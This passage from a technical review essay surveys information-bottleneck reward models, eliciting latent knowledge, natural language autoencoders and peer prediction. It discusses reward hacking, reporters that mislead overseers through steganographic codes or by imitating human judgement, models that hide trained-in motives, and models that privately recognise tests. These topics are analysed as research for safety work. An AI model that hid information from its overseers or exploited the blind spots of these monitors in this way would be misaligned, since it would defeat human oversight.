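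−log { e^r(w) / (e^r(w) + e^r(l)) } + β × (penalty for w + penalty for l).

The first term is the standard loss for reward models, which penalises backwards rankings as DPO does. Miao and colleagues start from a penalty only on information unrelated to the label, but the loss they train on also penalises relevant information.

### Results against standard reward models

The first experiments were simulations in which a large reward model replaced the human annotators. It labelled the training data and later scored the language model's responses to check whether they were really improving. With a standard reward model, the language model's reward kept rising while the large model's score eventually fell. With InfoRM, both kept rising, even when Miao and colleagues had flipped 25% of the labels. However, any bias that the large model shared with InfoRM would have looked like an improvement.

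In a test using real human preferences, GPT-4 compared responses from Vicuna-7B trained with InfoRM and the same model trained with a standard reward model. The InfoRM version won 54% of comparisons and lost 12% to 13% on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with the rest tied. On summaries of Reddit posts, it won 70% and lost 12%. The two reward models predicted human choices almost equally well on familiar data (73.7% against 73.6% for helpfulness). InfoRM did better on unfamiliar data, such as TruthfulQA (46.9% against 40.6%), and when used to train a language model.

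In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and added a penalty on outliers, described below. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of wins and losses against a standard reward model combined with the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model.

| Model | Helpfulness, InfoRM | Harmlessness, InfoRM | Harmlessness, InfoRM with outlier penalty |
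|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64 / 10 | 35 / 28 | 43 / 16 |
| Llama3-8B | 63 / 12 | 25 / 27 | 42 / 19 |
| Mistral-7B | 71 / 9 | 38 / 33 | 45 / 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 / 15 | 30 / 38 | 34 / 27 |

InfoRM won easily on helpfulness. On harmlessness, where failures matter most for safety, the bottleneck alone was slightly behind on one model and clearly behind on another. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that some reward hacking remained on this kind of data. The bottleneck still helped, since InfoRM won 64% to 70% of harmlessness comparisons against a standard reward model with no penalty. But adding a well-known penalty on the language model helped harmlessness about as much as changing the reward model did.

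### Outliers as a sign of reward hacking

Miao and colleagues noticed that responses showing reward hacking tended to lie far from ordinary ones in InfoRM's compressed space. Their first detector, from 2024, groups the trained model's responses into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from before reinforcement learning, and sums these distances, weighted by cluster size. In one run with a standard reward model, the total jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared. The researchers suggest stopping training when the total changes by more than ten times its average earlier change.

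The 2025 version uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction in units of its usual spread. If ordinary responses typically vary by 0.1 in some direction, a response 0.5 away from the average counts as 5 units away. The detector flags a response if fewer than 1% of ordinary responses would be that far out, and the share of flagged responses indicates how severe the hacking is. The outlier penalty subtracts a multiple of the distance from the reward during training.

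Across four models and fifteen datasets, the responses that GPT-4 judged to be hacked were usually outliers in the internal representations of the reward model with an information bottleneck. This didn't hold for a standard reward model, where outliers were often normal responses. However, GPT-4's judgments covered known kinds of hacking, namely excessive caution, missing the point of the request, and padding or repetition.

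The detector also has the same blind spots as the reward. If the encoder has discarded some feature, two responses that differ only in that feature have the same compressed representation. A language model could therefore exploit the difference without changing the reward or triggering the detector.

### Length and a rare hazard

The bottleneck discards the information that is least useful for predicting the label. Suppose the longer response wins 70% of comparisons. Length then provides 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 bits about which response people chose. Suppose also that in 0.1% of comparisons, exactly one response recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, and people always reject it. The hazard provides a full bit in those comparisons and nothing in the others, for an average of 0.001 bits.

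| | Which response is longer | Which response, if any, has the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the label | 0.119 bits | 0.001 bits |
| Information about the input | 1 bit | 0.0124 bits |
| Net value at β = 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.0004 |
| Net value at β = 0.1 | 0.019 | −0.0002 |

The hazard is cheap to record because there is usually nothing to record, but it is worth even less than it costs at β = 0.1, the setting that worked best in Miao and colleagues' tests. The bottleneck then keeps length and discards the hazard. At β = 0.05 it should keep both, but it would lose only 0.0004 bits by missing the hazard, so training has almost no reason to learn it. (These are figures for an ideal bottleneck that sees both responses at once. InfoRM encodes each response separately, so its thresholds will differ.)

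A standard reward model, like one with a bottleneck, gains very little by learning the hazard, but it isn't penalized for keeping the information. Bits measure how often a feature settles a comparison, not how much harm follows from getting it wrong.

Designers can change how often the hazard decides a comparison by choosing which comparisons to collect. If it decided 10% of them, it would carry 0.1 bits, nearly as much as length. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models human judgement as a channel with limited capacity and proves that extra labels alone can't overcome that limit. It similarly advises designers to decide where to use that capacity. But choosing comparisons to target the hazard requires knowing about it in advance, which the bottleneck was supposed to make unnecessary.

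### When a bottleneck can remove length

On about a dozen datasets, Miao and colleagues found that language models trained with InfoRM wrote shorter responses than those trained with a standard reward model. Length can predict the label for two different reasons, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the example.

Suppose people care about detail and not about length itself. The more detailed response wins 75% of the time and is also the longer one 90% of the time. The longer response then wins 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of comparisons, as before. But once the representation records which response is more detailed, length doesn't help predict the label, so dropping it compresses the representation without making predictions worse. If people (or careless annotators) reward length itself, length still helps predict the label after everything else is known, and the bottleneck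 may keep it. "Irrelevant" therefore means irrelevant to the labels, which isn't the same as irrelevant to what people want.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, argue that general compression can't guarantee that a bias is removed, because the objective has no term for that bias. They tested this by adding "Yes, you are right." to responses in the training data. In one condition, the phrase appeared in 80% of training pairs and was in the preferred response 70% of the time. They then added it to the worse response in each test pair. The standard reward model's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 79.7%, and InfoRM's from 86.4% to 84.0%.

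InfoRM was clearly less dependent on the phrase but still used it. When the phrase instead appeared in the rejected response 70% of the time, adding it to the worse response raised InfoRM's accuracy from 89.5% to 91.9%. InfoRM seems to have treated the phrase as a sign of a better or worse response, depending on the labels. These differences are small, however, and when only 40% of the pairs contained the phrase, usually in the preferred response, InfoRM's accuracy didn't fall at all.

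Li and colleagues propose naming the bias and penalising it directly. Their method, DIR, maximises

I(preference; prompt and responses) − λ I(preference; bias),

where the preference is the reward model's own prediction. A second network tries to guess the bias, such as which response is longer, from the reward model's internal representation, and training makes this harder. In the 80% condition, DIR's accuracy fell by only one point, from 87.2% to 86.2%.

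Length was harder to remove. On a separate benchmark, the correlation between length and reward was 0.53 for the standard model and still 0.47 for DIR. The preferred responses in that training data were shorter on average (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt), so the preference for length may have come partly from the underlying language model rather than the labels. My 70% example would not capture such a bias.

 

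Li and colleagues also trained two Llama models against InfoRM, and the models' average scores on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed (−0.03 and −0.34 points). Training against an ordinary open reward model raised the averages by 0.48 and 1.26 points. InfoRM competes with Li and colleagues' own method, and these tests don't measure human preferences, but the results are much less favourable to InfoRM than GPT-4's evaluations in the original papers.

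### Shorter responses and untested hazards

Even a successful reduction in length can hide a new problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with a direct penalty on length. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

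Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can reliably show whether a correction removed a bias, shifted the pressure to another feature or overcorrected. This is true even if the test uses the true reward, because the language model's responses change once it trains against the corrected reward model. They recommend measuring those new responses for several features at once, including length, confidence and sycophancy. Their theorem concerns corrections aimed at a single feature, and InfoRM's correction isn't aimed at one. Still, shorter responses after training with InfoRM don't by themselves show that the language model stopped exploiting its reward.

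The worry about rare hazards remains largely untested. The main InfoRM experiments measure average accuracy, GPT-4's verdicts, response length and the share of outliers. A reward model that had to guess whenever the hazard determined the preferred response would lose only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy, far less than the usual differences between InfoRM and a standard model. Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't test rare cues either, because their planted phrase appeared in at least 20% of training pairs, at least 200 times as often as the hazard in the example. A direct test would plant a cue that determines the preferred response in 0.1% of comparisons and measure accuracy on those comparisons alone, at several values of β.

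## Bottlenecks meant to make a model report what it knows

A reward model learns to predict people's judgements, and people can be fooled. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report facts it has worked out but people can't check. Several proposals for solving this problem, known as ELK, force a model's knowledge through a channel people can read.

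### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people like best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera films a fake picture of it. The predicted footage would look perfect, but the predictor could hardly have forecast it without representing the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

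Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on easy cases, where they are sure of the answers. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms and answers from that.
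- The human simulator looks only at the actions and the footage, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people are right, so they have the same training loss. They disagree when the footage would fool a person, which is when the answer matters most. If the training labels contain mistakes, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it reproduces them.

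Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case. One person proposes a method, another describes a plausible situation in which it would fail, and one such counterexample is enough to reject it. A method rejected this way might still work in most situations.

### Answers that another model has to use

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of them by the counterexamples they face.

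Some proposals rewarded the reporter for giving varied answers. The human simulator always gives the same answer for the same footage, while the direct translator's answer depends on what really happened. But a reporter can also produce variety by treating the predictor's internal state as a random seed and picking any situation that fits the footage.

Rewarding mutual information between the internal state and the answers wouldn't help. If a reporter always gives the same answers for the same state, this mutual information equals the entropy of the answers, so the objective again rewards variety. Answers assigned to states at random would carry information about the state, but hardly anyone could decode it.

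The prize-winning idea was to reward answers that another model, with limited computing power, can use for some task. In one version, a reporter sees the first part of a video, and a forecaster has to predict the rest using only the reporter's answers to its questions. The reporter also trains on questions that people have answered, to keep its language normal. What the system understands about the scene can then affect the forecast only if the reporter expresses it in human concepts.

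Suppose a thief has stolen the diamond in half of the videos, and fake footage hides the theft until the second part. The table shows how four reporters might answer when asked whether the diamond is there.

| Reporter | Diamond safe | Diamond stolen | Entropy of the answer | Information about the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | "Yes" | "Yes" | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Random | "Yes" or "No" | "Yes" or "No" | 1 bit | 0 bits |
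| Direct translator | "Yes" | "No" | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Coded | "Yes" | "Yes, it is" | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The forecaster can tell when the pedestal will turn out to be empty from the direct translator's answers, but not from the human simulator's, so the honest reporter should be more useful. The random reporter would do well if only variety counted, but it doesn't help the forecaster either.

### Codes and convenient fictions

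The coded reporter is a problem because it helps the forecaster as much as the direct translator does, even though it always tells people that the diamond is safe. It can also answer every easy question correctly, because it needs the code only for thefts that people can't see. The Alignment Research Center calls this simple steganography, which means hiding a message in the phrasing of an innocent one, and considers it almost always possible.

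A reporter could also encode information in its answers to questions that people can't answer. Suppose there are 20 such questions, unrelated to each other, and the true answer to each is "yes" 10% of the time. Truthful answers would carry 0.47 bits each, or 9.4 bits in total. Arbitrary answers can carry 20 bits, enough to pick out one of a million situations. A code can therefore be more informative than the truth unless the true answers are as unpredictable as coin flips.

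The designers of the split predictor had expected hidden messages. They suggested penalising long or high-entropy answers and training another network to detect questions and answers that don't sound human. When a critic asked about steganography, they replied that an entropy penalty would discourage needless variation, provided that coded answers have more entropy than true ones. That condition holds for the 20 questions but not for the table, where coded and true answers both have 1 bit of entropy. They agreed that the penalty doesn't solve the general problem.

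Other contestants restricted the reporter to a few fixed answers, such as yes and no, and required its answers to be consistent with each other. A reporter could still encode a message in which coherent but false story it gives. For example, almost any answer about what is happening on the dark side of the moon is consistent with the rest, because it has no bearing on most other questions. Designers could exclude such irrelevant questions, but when tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant details open, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The reporter's answer to that question might then depend on what it signals to the forecaster. The Alignment Research Center gave these proposals prizes despite this counterexample because it requires an efficient code of this kind to exist, which the center regards as an additional pessimistic assumption.

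The forecaster could also bypass the reporter's understanding by querying the reporter only about what the footage shows and doing the reasoning itself. A human simulator could answer those queries well enough. The designers proposed the same penalties against this, and admitted that a forecaster limited to human concepts might predict less accurately than an unrestricted one. They hoped a short summary, such as whether the diamond is in the room, would often be enough.

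Changing who uses the answers doesn't remove the problem. A person trying to predict the footage may find the human simulator's answers more helpful than true ones, because they describe a world that works as the person expects. Another prize-winning proposal had the predictor hand part of its work to an AI that reasons in human terms, on the theory that this AI could do useful work only if it received an honest description of the scene. The Alignment Research Center replied that the predictor could describe a fictional computer in the corner of the room, running whatever calculation the predictor needed. The AI would then work out the result from a description that had nothing to do with the vault.

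Compression can favour the human simulator too. Some contestants wanted to shrink the predictor's state until it could answer many questions but no longer reveal the footage. A compressor could do this by working out what a person would believe and storing only that, which can take less space than an honest translation because it discards everything a person wouldn't understand. The Alignment Research Center was unsure whether such a scheme would be computationally feasible, and expected a real compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

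### Turning activations into English and back

The most common version of the prize-winning idea trained a second model to guess the predictor's activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes as it runs. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a similar system for language models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model under study:

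1. The verbaliser receives the activation at one token, usually from about two-thirds of the way through the network, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its squared error and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make this error small.

If the guesser's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width centred on the reconstruction, the log-probability it gives the true activation is a constant minus a multiple of the squared error. Lowering the error therefore raises the variational lower bound on the mutual information between the activation and its description.

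This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In early runs, some descriptions turned into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to this starting point.

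They measure reconstruction by the share of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. This share was 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training and rose to 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished systems.

The descriptions have helped auditors. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions included "Russian" long before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. In another test, an auditing agent investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to hide this. With the descriptions, the agent could identify the model's motive even without access to its training data.

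The closest case to ELK is detecting whether a model privately recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the descriptions referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of ordinary coding sessions. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned in its visible text that it was being tested. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the share of transcripts flagged.

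Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this doesn't show that the model believes it is being tested. An internal state that registers artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. The experiment does show that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and ordinary use, which may be enough to justify a closer look by an auditor.

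### False claims that help reconstruction

The verbaliser's descriptions also contain many false statements. For instance, a description of a passage on a Korean dynasty may include a king or a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading for themes that recur across several tokens, not for details.

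Naming the wrong king can still help the reconstructor, because the name indicates the right country and period. When the researchers deleted single claims, losing a true one hurt reconstruction more on average than losing a false one, but losing a false claim related to the passage hurt more than losing an unrelated one. The pattern was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which audits 1,517 claims about ordinary web text, also treats whether a claim's wording matters to reconstruction as separate from whether the claim is true.

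Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that the descriptions are true. If the descriptions are relabelled one-to-one and the reconstructor reverses the relabelling, the score stays the same, but a person reading the descriptions sees different claims.

Such a swap is possible in theory, but Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started a system with implausible descriptions. After training, it explained nearly as much of the variance as the standard system (0.68 compared with 0.70), but judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard system.

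Denamganaï then tested what a reader can learn from descriptions of activations in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a true account of some aspect of the conversation and several versions with one or two details changed, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark". A reader scores 0% if it ranks the accounts no better with the real descriptions than with shuffled ones, and 100% if it always ranks the true account first.

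| Evidence given to a language model judge | Score at telling the true account from its rivals |
|---|---|
| Description, Qwen | 12% |
| Description, Gemma | about 25% |
| Full conversation, either model | 92% to 100% |

Yet for Qwen, automated readers scored 58% to 74% on the easier task of telling which conversation a description came from. The descriptions are much better for identifying an activation than for telling a true claim about it from a plausible false one. This isn't surprising, because training never compares a true description with a false one.

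Secret codes don't seem to be the main cause of the failure. In these systems, a false statement in ordinary English can help reconstruction without any code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. When Denamganaï had Gemma's reconstructor read Qwen's descriptions, it distinguished true accounts from false ones as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did. When Qwen's reconstructor read Gemma's descriptions, there was some sign of a private convention, but it didn't explain the failure.

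### Facts that the text doesn't settle

The descriptions would be more valuable if they revealed facts about the model itself, since a reader who has the conversation can already check what it contains. Denamganaï tested one such fact, whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A simple classifier could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers recovered little of the information from them.

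In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that their scores on a similar task stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's classifier is evidence against this explanation, although it worked on different models.

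Other results from Bazzani and Mossing are more encouraging. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate reading descriptions of its own activations than reading the text itself. The data-processing inequality means the descriptions can't contain more information about the writer than the text and the model's weights together, but they can make that information easier to use. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the advantage may shrink as models improve.

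More training on reconstruction didn't always help. The descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods behind a mathematical answer, even as the reconstruction reward rose. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that details useful for reconstruction had replaced details useful to an auditor.

In another experiment, a language model judge scored the descriptions for truth during the last 50 training steps, rewarding claims it could verify and penalising those it could refute. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere. When the judge's reward applied throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, because a description that makes no definite claims cannot be wrong.

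However, the judge can check only claims about the text. This leaves the original ELK question of whether accuracy on the easy cases, here claims about the text, carries over to claims about the model's hidden reasoning.

### An impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues turned the two-reporter problem into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026). They define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable. Suppose an agent learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. All the training labels are right, but the engineer would miss certain subtle bugs. An agent that reports its own best guess and one that predicts the engineer's label behave identically in training but differently on those bugs.

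The theorem has three conditions:

- The reward depends on whether the answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Training may then produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest agent. The theorem doesn't give a probability for this. A companion result shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, then, under further technical conditions, every agent that performs optimally is dishonest.

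Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. This removes the problem of translating between the predictor's concepts and human ones, which the human-concepts bottleneck was partly meant to solve. Their setting is therefore easier than the full ELK problem, and their negative result isn't due to a failure of translation.

As stated, the theorem doesn't cover the bottleneck methods. The split predictor is rewarded for accurate forecasts as well as for matching people's answers, so a human simulator that loses information should score worse than a direct translator instead of equally well. A natural language autoencoder is even further from the theorem's conditions, because its basic reward comes from comparing activations, not from an evaluator's judgement of truth.

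These methods can still fail even though the theorem doesn't cover them. A bottleneck can break the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator but leave the direct translator tied with the coded reporter, which forecasts equally well and answers the same easy questions correctly. If the code is easier to learn than an honest translation, training may well produce the coded reporter. In natural language autoencoders, Denamganaï's proof shows that the tie is exact for any one-to-one rewriting of the descriptions. Only the starting point and the penalty for moving away from it favour descriptions that people would read correctly, and both depend on Claude's original guesses.

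## Mutual information as a score for truthful reports

Methods for eliciting latent knowledge deal with reports that nobody can check. Peer prediction addresses the same problem by scoring each report on how much it reveals about someone else's report on the same question. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the idea in 2005 for feedback from people, and researchers have since applied it to language models.

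Paying people to agree would be simpler, but it can reward lying. Suppose two graders mark essays as good or bad, each makes a mistake 10% of the time, and 95% of the essays are good. A grader who thinks an essay is bad should still expect the other to call it good 64% of the time, so she earns more by writing "good". The two could also agree every time by writing "good" without reading the essays.

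In *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) proposed paying each person the mutual information between their report and a randomly chosen peer's. Someone who always reports "good" then earns nothing, because a report that never varies has zero mutual information with any other report.

### Why lying doesn't pay

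Suppose instead that half of the essays are good. Two honest graders with 10% error rates agree on 82% of essays, and the mutual information between their reports is 0.32 bits. If one of them reverses her verdict on a random fifth of the essays, they agree on 69%, and the mutual information falls to 0.11 bits.

The data-processing inequality covers every distortion of this kind. The grader's report is connected to her peer's only through what she saw in the essay, so altering her judgement before she reports it cannot make it more informative about the peer's report. This holds even if the peer is lying, as long as the two don't coordinate. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that no other way of reporting scores higher, whatever the others do.

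However, a grader who reverses *every* verdict still earns 0.32 bits, like the contrary witness. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no truthful payment rule can always rank honesty above such renamings if its designer knows nothing about how the answers are distributed. They aren't very worried, because they consider renaming unnatural, risky and as much effort as telling the truth. This is plausible for people, but a model trained on the score alone would still need something besides the score to tie its reports to their usual meanings.

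The payment also encourages graders to read the essays, since a random verdict earns nothing. But if none of the other graders reads them, a grader who does will also earn nothing.

### Determinant mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck's rule depends on the true probabilities, but the designer sees only the reports. Miller and colleagues' original method assumed that the designer knew the probabilities. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, from 2004, instead asks people to forecast everyone else's answers and rewards answers that are more common than forecast. Its guarantees require a very large number of people.

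Estimating Shannon mutual information from a few questions doesn't work well. Suppose two graders toss coins to mark two essays. A quarter of the time, each grader marks one essay "good" and the other "bad", and the mutual information calculated from those marks is 1 bit. On average, the graders would score 0.25 bits despite knowing nothing about the essays. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) notes that no estimator of Shannon mutual information is right on average for a fixed number of samples.

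Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, replaced it with determinant mutual information. Put the joint probabilities of the two reports in a square table and take the absolute value of its determinant. For two possible answers, this is

|p(good, good) × p(bad, bad) − p(good, bad) × p(bad, good)|.

The honest graders score 0.41 × 0.41 − 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.16. The maximum is 0.25, and unrelated reports score 0. If a grader changes a share e of her "good" verdicts to "bad" and a share f of her "bad" verdicts to "good", her score is multiplied by |1 − e − f|. This factor is never more than 1, so lying can't raise her score. Reversing a random fifth of the verdicts multiplies the score by 0.6, but reversing all of them leaves it unchanged.

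A determinant contains only products and sums, which makes it much easier to estimate than a logarithm. Kong's payment splits the questions into two batches, counts the answers in each, and multiplies the two determinants. Here is an example with eleven essays:

| Graders' answers | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both "good" | 3 | 2 |
| A "good", B "bad" | 1 | 0 |
| A "bad", B "good" | 0 | 1 |
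| Both "bad" | 2 | 2 |
| Determinant | 3 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 6 | 2 × 2 − 0 × 1 = 4 |

Each grader earns 6 × 4 = 24. If grader A had reversed every answer, the determinants would have been −6 and −4, and the payment would still have been 24. Graders who toss coins earn zero on average, because positive and negative determinants cancel out. In general, the average payment is proportional to the square of the determinant mutual information.

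Multiplying the batches discards the sign, so graders with opposite tastes can earn as much as graders who agree. If honest graders usually agree, keeping the sign would penalise a single grader who reversed everything, but not two graders who both did.

Each batch needs at least as many questions as there are possible answers, so yes-or-no reports need four questions across the two batches. Aznag and colleagues prove that four is the minimum, because no useful measure of this kind has an unbiased estimator with three or fewer pairs of yes-or-no reports. With four or five pairs, Kong's measure is the only one that has an unbiased estimator, apart from rescaled versions of it. With six pairs, other measures have one too.

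A payment that is right on average can still be imprecise. With only four essays, the honest graders would earn nothing about seven times out of eight, because the payment is zero unless both graders use both answers in both batches. The determinant can also miss information when there are three or more answers. If a grader's "okay" and "fail" predict exactly the same things about the peer's report, the determinant is zero, however informative her "good" is. Aznag and colleagues describe another measure that avoids this problem and needs no more than three questions on average, but sometimes many more.

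### Three models judging a fourth

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, used Kong's payment to improve answers to exam questions. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generates answers, and three models of about the same size judge whether each answer is correct. Over ten rounds, with eight questions at a time, the method adjusts each judge's probabilities towards verdicts that earn a higher payment, without changing any model's weights. A majority vote then decides the final answer.

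| Test | Best of four baselines | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gains on MMLU and ARC-Challenge are large, though the GPQA result is still below chance. On MMLU, the three judges started at 42%, 46% and 63% accuracy and all ended at 68% or 69%, so they did more than copy the best of the three. It is less clear that Kong's determinant-based reward caused the gains. None of the baselines rewards the judges simply for agreeing with each other, so the comparison can't separate the effect of Kong's reward from the effect of letting three models reach a consensus.

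Chen and colleagues also prove that the judges converge to truthful reporting. Their proof assumes that the judges stay close to a truthful reference policy, which ties the reports to the truth in a way the score alone does not. They also assume that the judges' errors are independent given the truth, reasoning that the models run separately. Separate models can't communicate, but they may still have learned the same mistakes, and one of the judges is the same model as the generator.

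### Using a weak model to score stronger ones

Counting answers in a table doesn't work for long free-form answers, which almost never repeat. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a language model, which they call the expert, to predict one participant's answer with and without seeing another's. The answer that the expert gets to see, the source, earns

log p(target answer | source answer) − log p(target answer).

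If the expert's probabilities are correct, the average of this score is the Shannon mutual information between the two answers. Before making its prediction, the expert also reads both participants' answers to three other questions, which gives it a chance to learn their habits.

The first of their two theorems assumes a shared prior, meaning that all participants and experts agree beforehand on how likely every combination of private answers is. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium rewards anyone more. The theorem doesn't rule out ties, so everyone could do just as well by systematically renaming their answers.

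Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic, since people have different experiences and models have different training data. Their second theorem lets priors differ, as long as they all come from the same population and there are enough experts and participants. The number of each must be at least

(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ),

where I₀ limits how strongly one answer can predict another, L₀ limits how much priors can disagree about an answer, and |A| is the number of possible answers. With probability 1 − δ, nobody can then gain more than ε by lying. For a question with four possible answers, I₀ + L₀ = 5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires about 3,900 experts and 3,900 participants.

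The main training experiment used one expert and four participants, so that guarantee doesn't cover its results. Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it with DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers, where the preferred answer in each pair was the one with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Having a model grade the answers directly worked less well, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters. The answers in the pairs came from four copies of Llama, only one of which was instructed to deceive, so most of the participants were honest.

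A weak expert can sometimes work better than a strong one because it depends on the source, so a misleading answer does more damage to its prediction. A strong expert can solve the problem itself and learns little from the source. When a model directly graded participants 5 to 20 times larger than itself, its scores were worse than random at identifying deception. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

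The pattern is somewhat uneven. When Qwen2.5-7B gave one honest answer and one deceptive answer, a 360-million-parameter expert scored the honest answer higher 79% of the time. A 3-billion-parameter expert did so only 44% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter expert did so 74% of the time.

Deliberate deception is also easier to detect than mistakes. The next table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

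| Size of expert or grader | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues say that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are always low, which could explain why the figures are small but not why the 7-billion-parameter expert gave higher scores to wrong answers. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. One possible reason is that models share more misconceptions about general knowledge than about mathematics, but the experiments don't test this.

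### Agreement on something other than the truth

Kong proved that the determinant payment can rank people by accuracy without an answer key. This requires at least three informative reporters whose errors are independent once the truth is known. Returning to the two graders and their evenly split essays shows what can happen without that independence:

| What both graders report | Accuracy | Shannon | Determinant |
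|---|---|---|---|
| Their own judgement, with separate errors | 90% | 0.32 bits | 0.16 |
| The opposite of their judgement | 10% | 0.32 bits | 0.16 |
| Their own judgement, with identical errors | 80% | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| Whether the essay is long | 50% | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| Always "good" | 50% | 0 bits | 0 |

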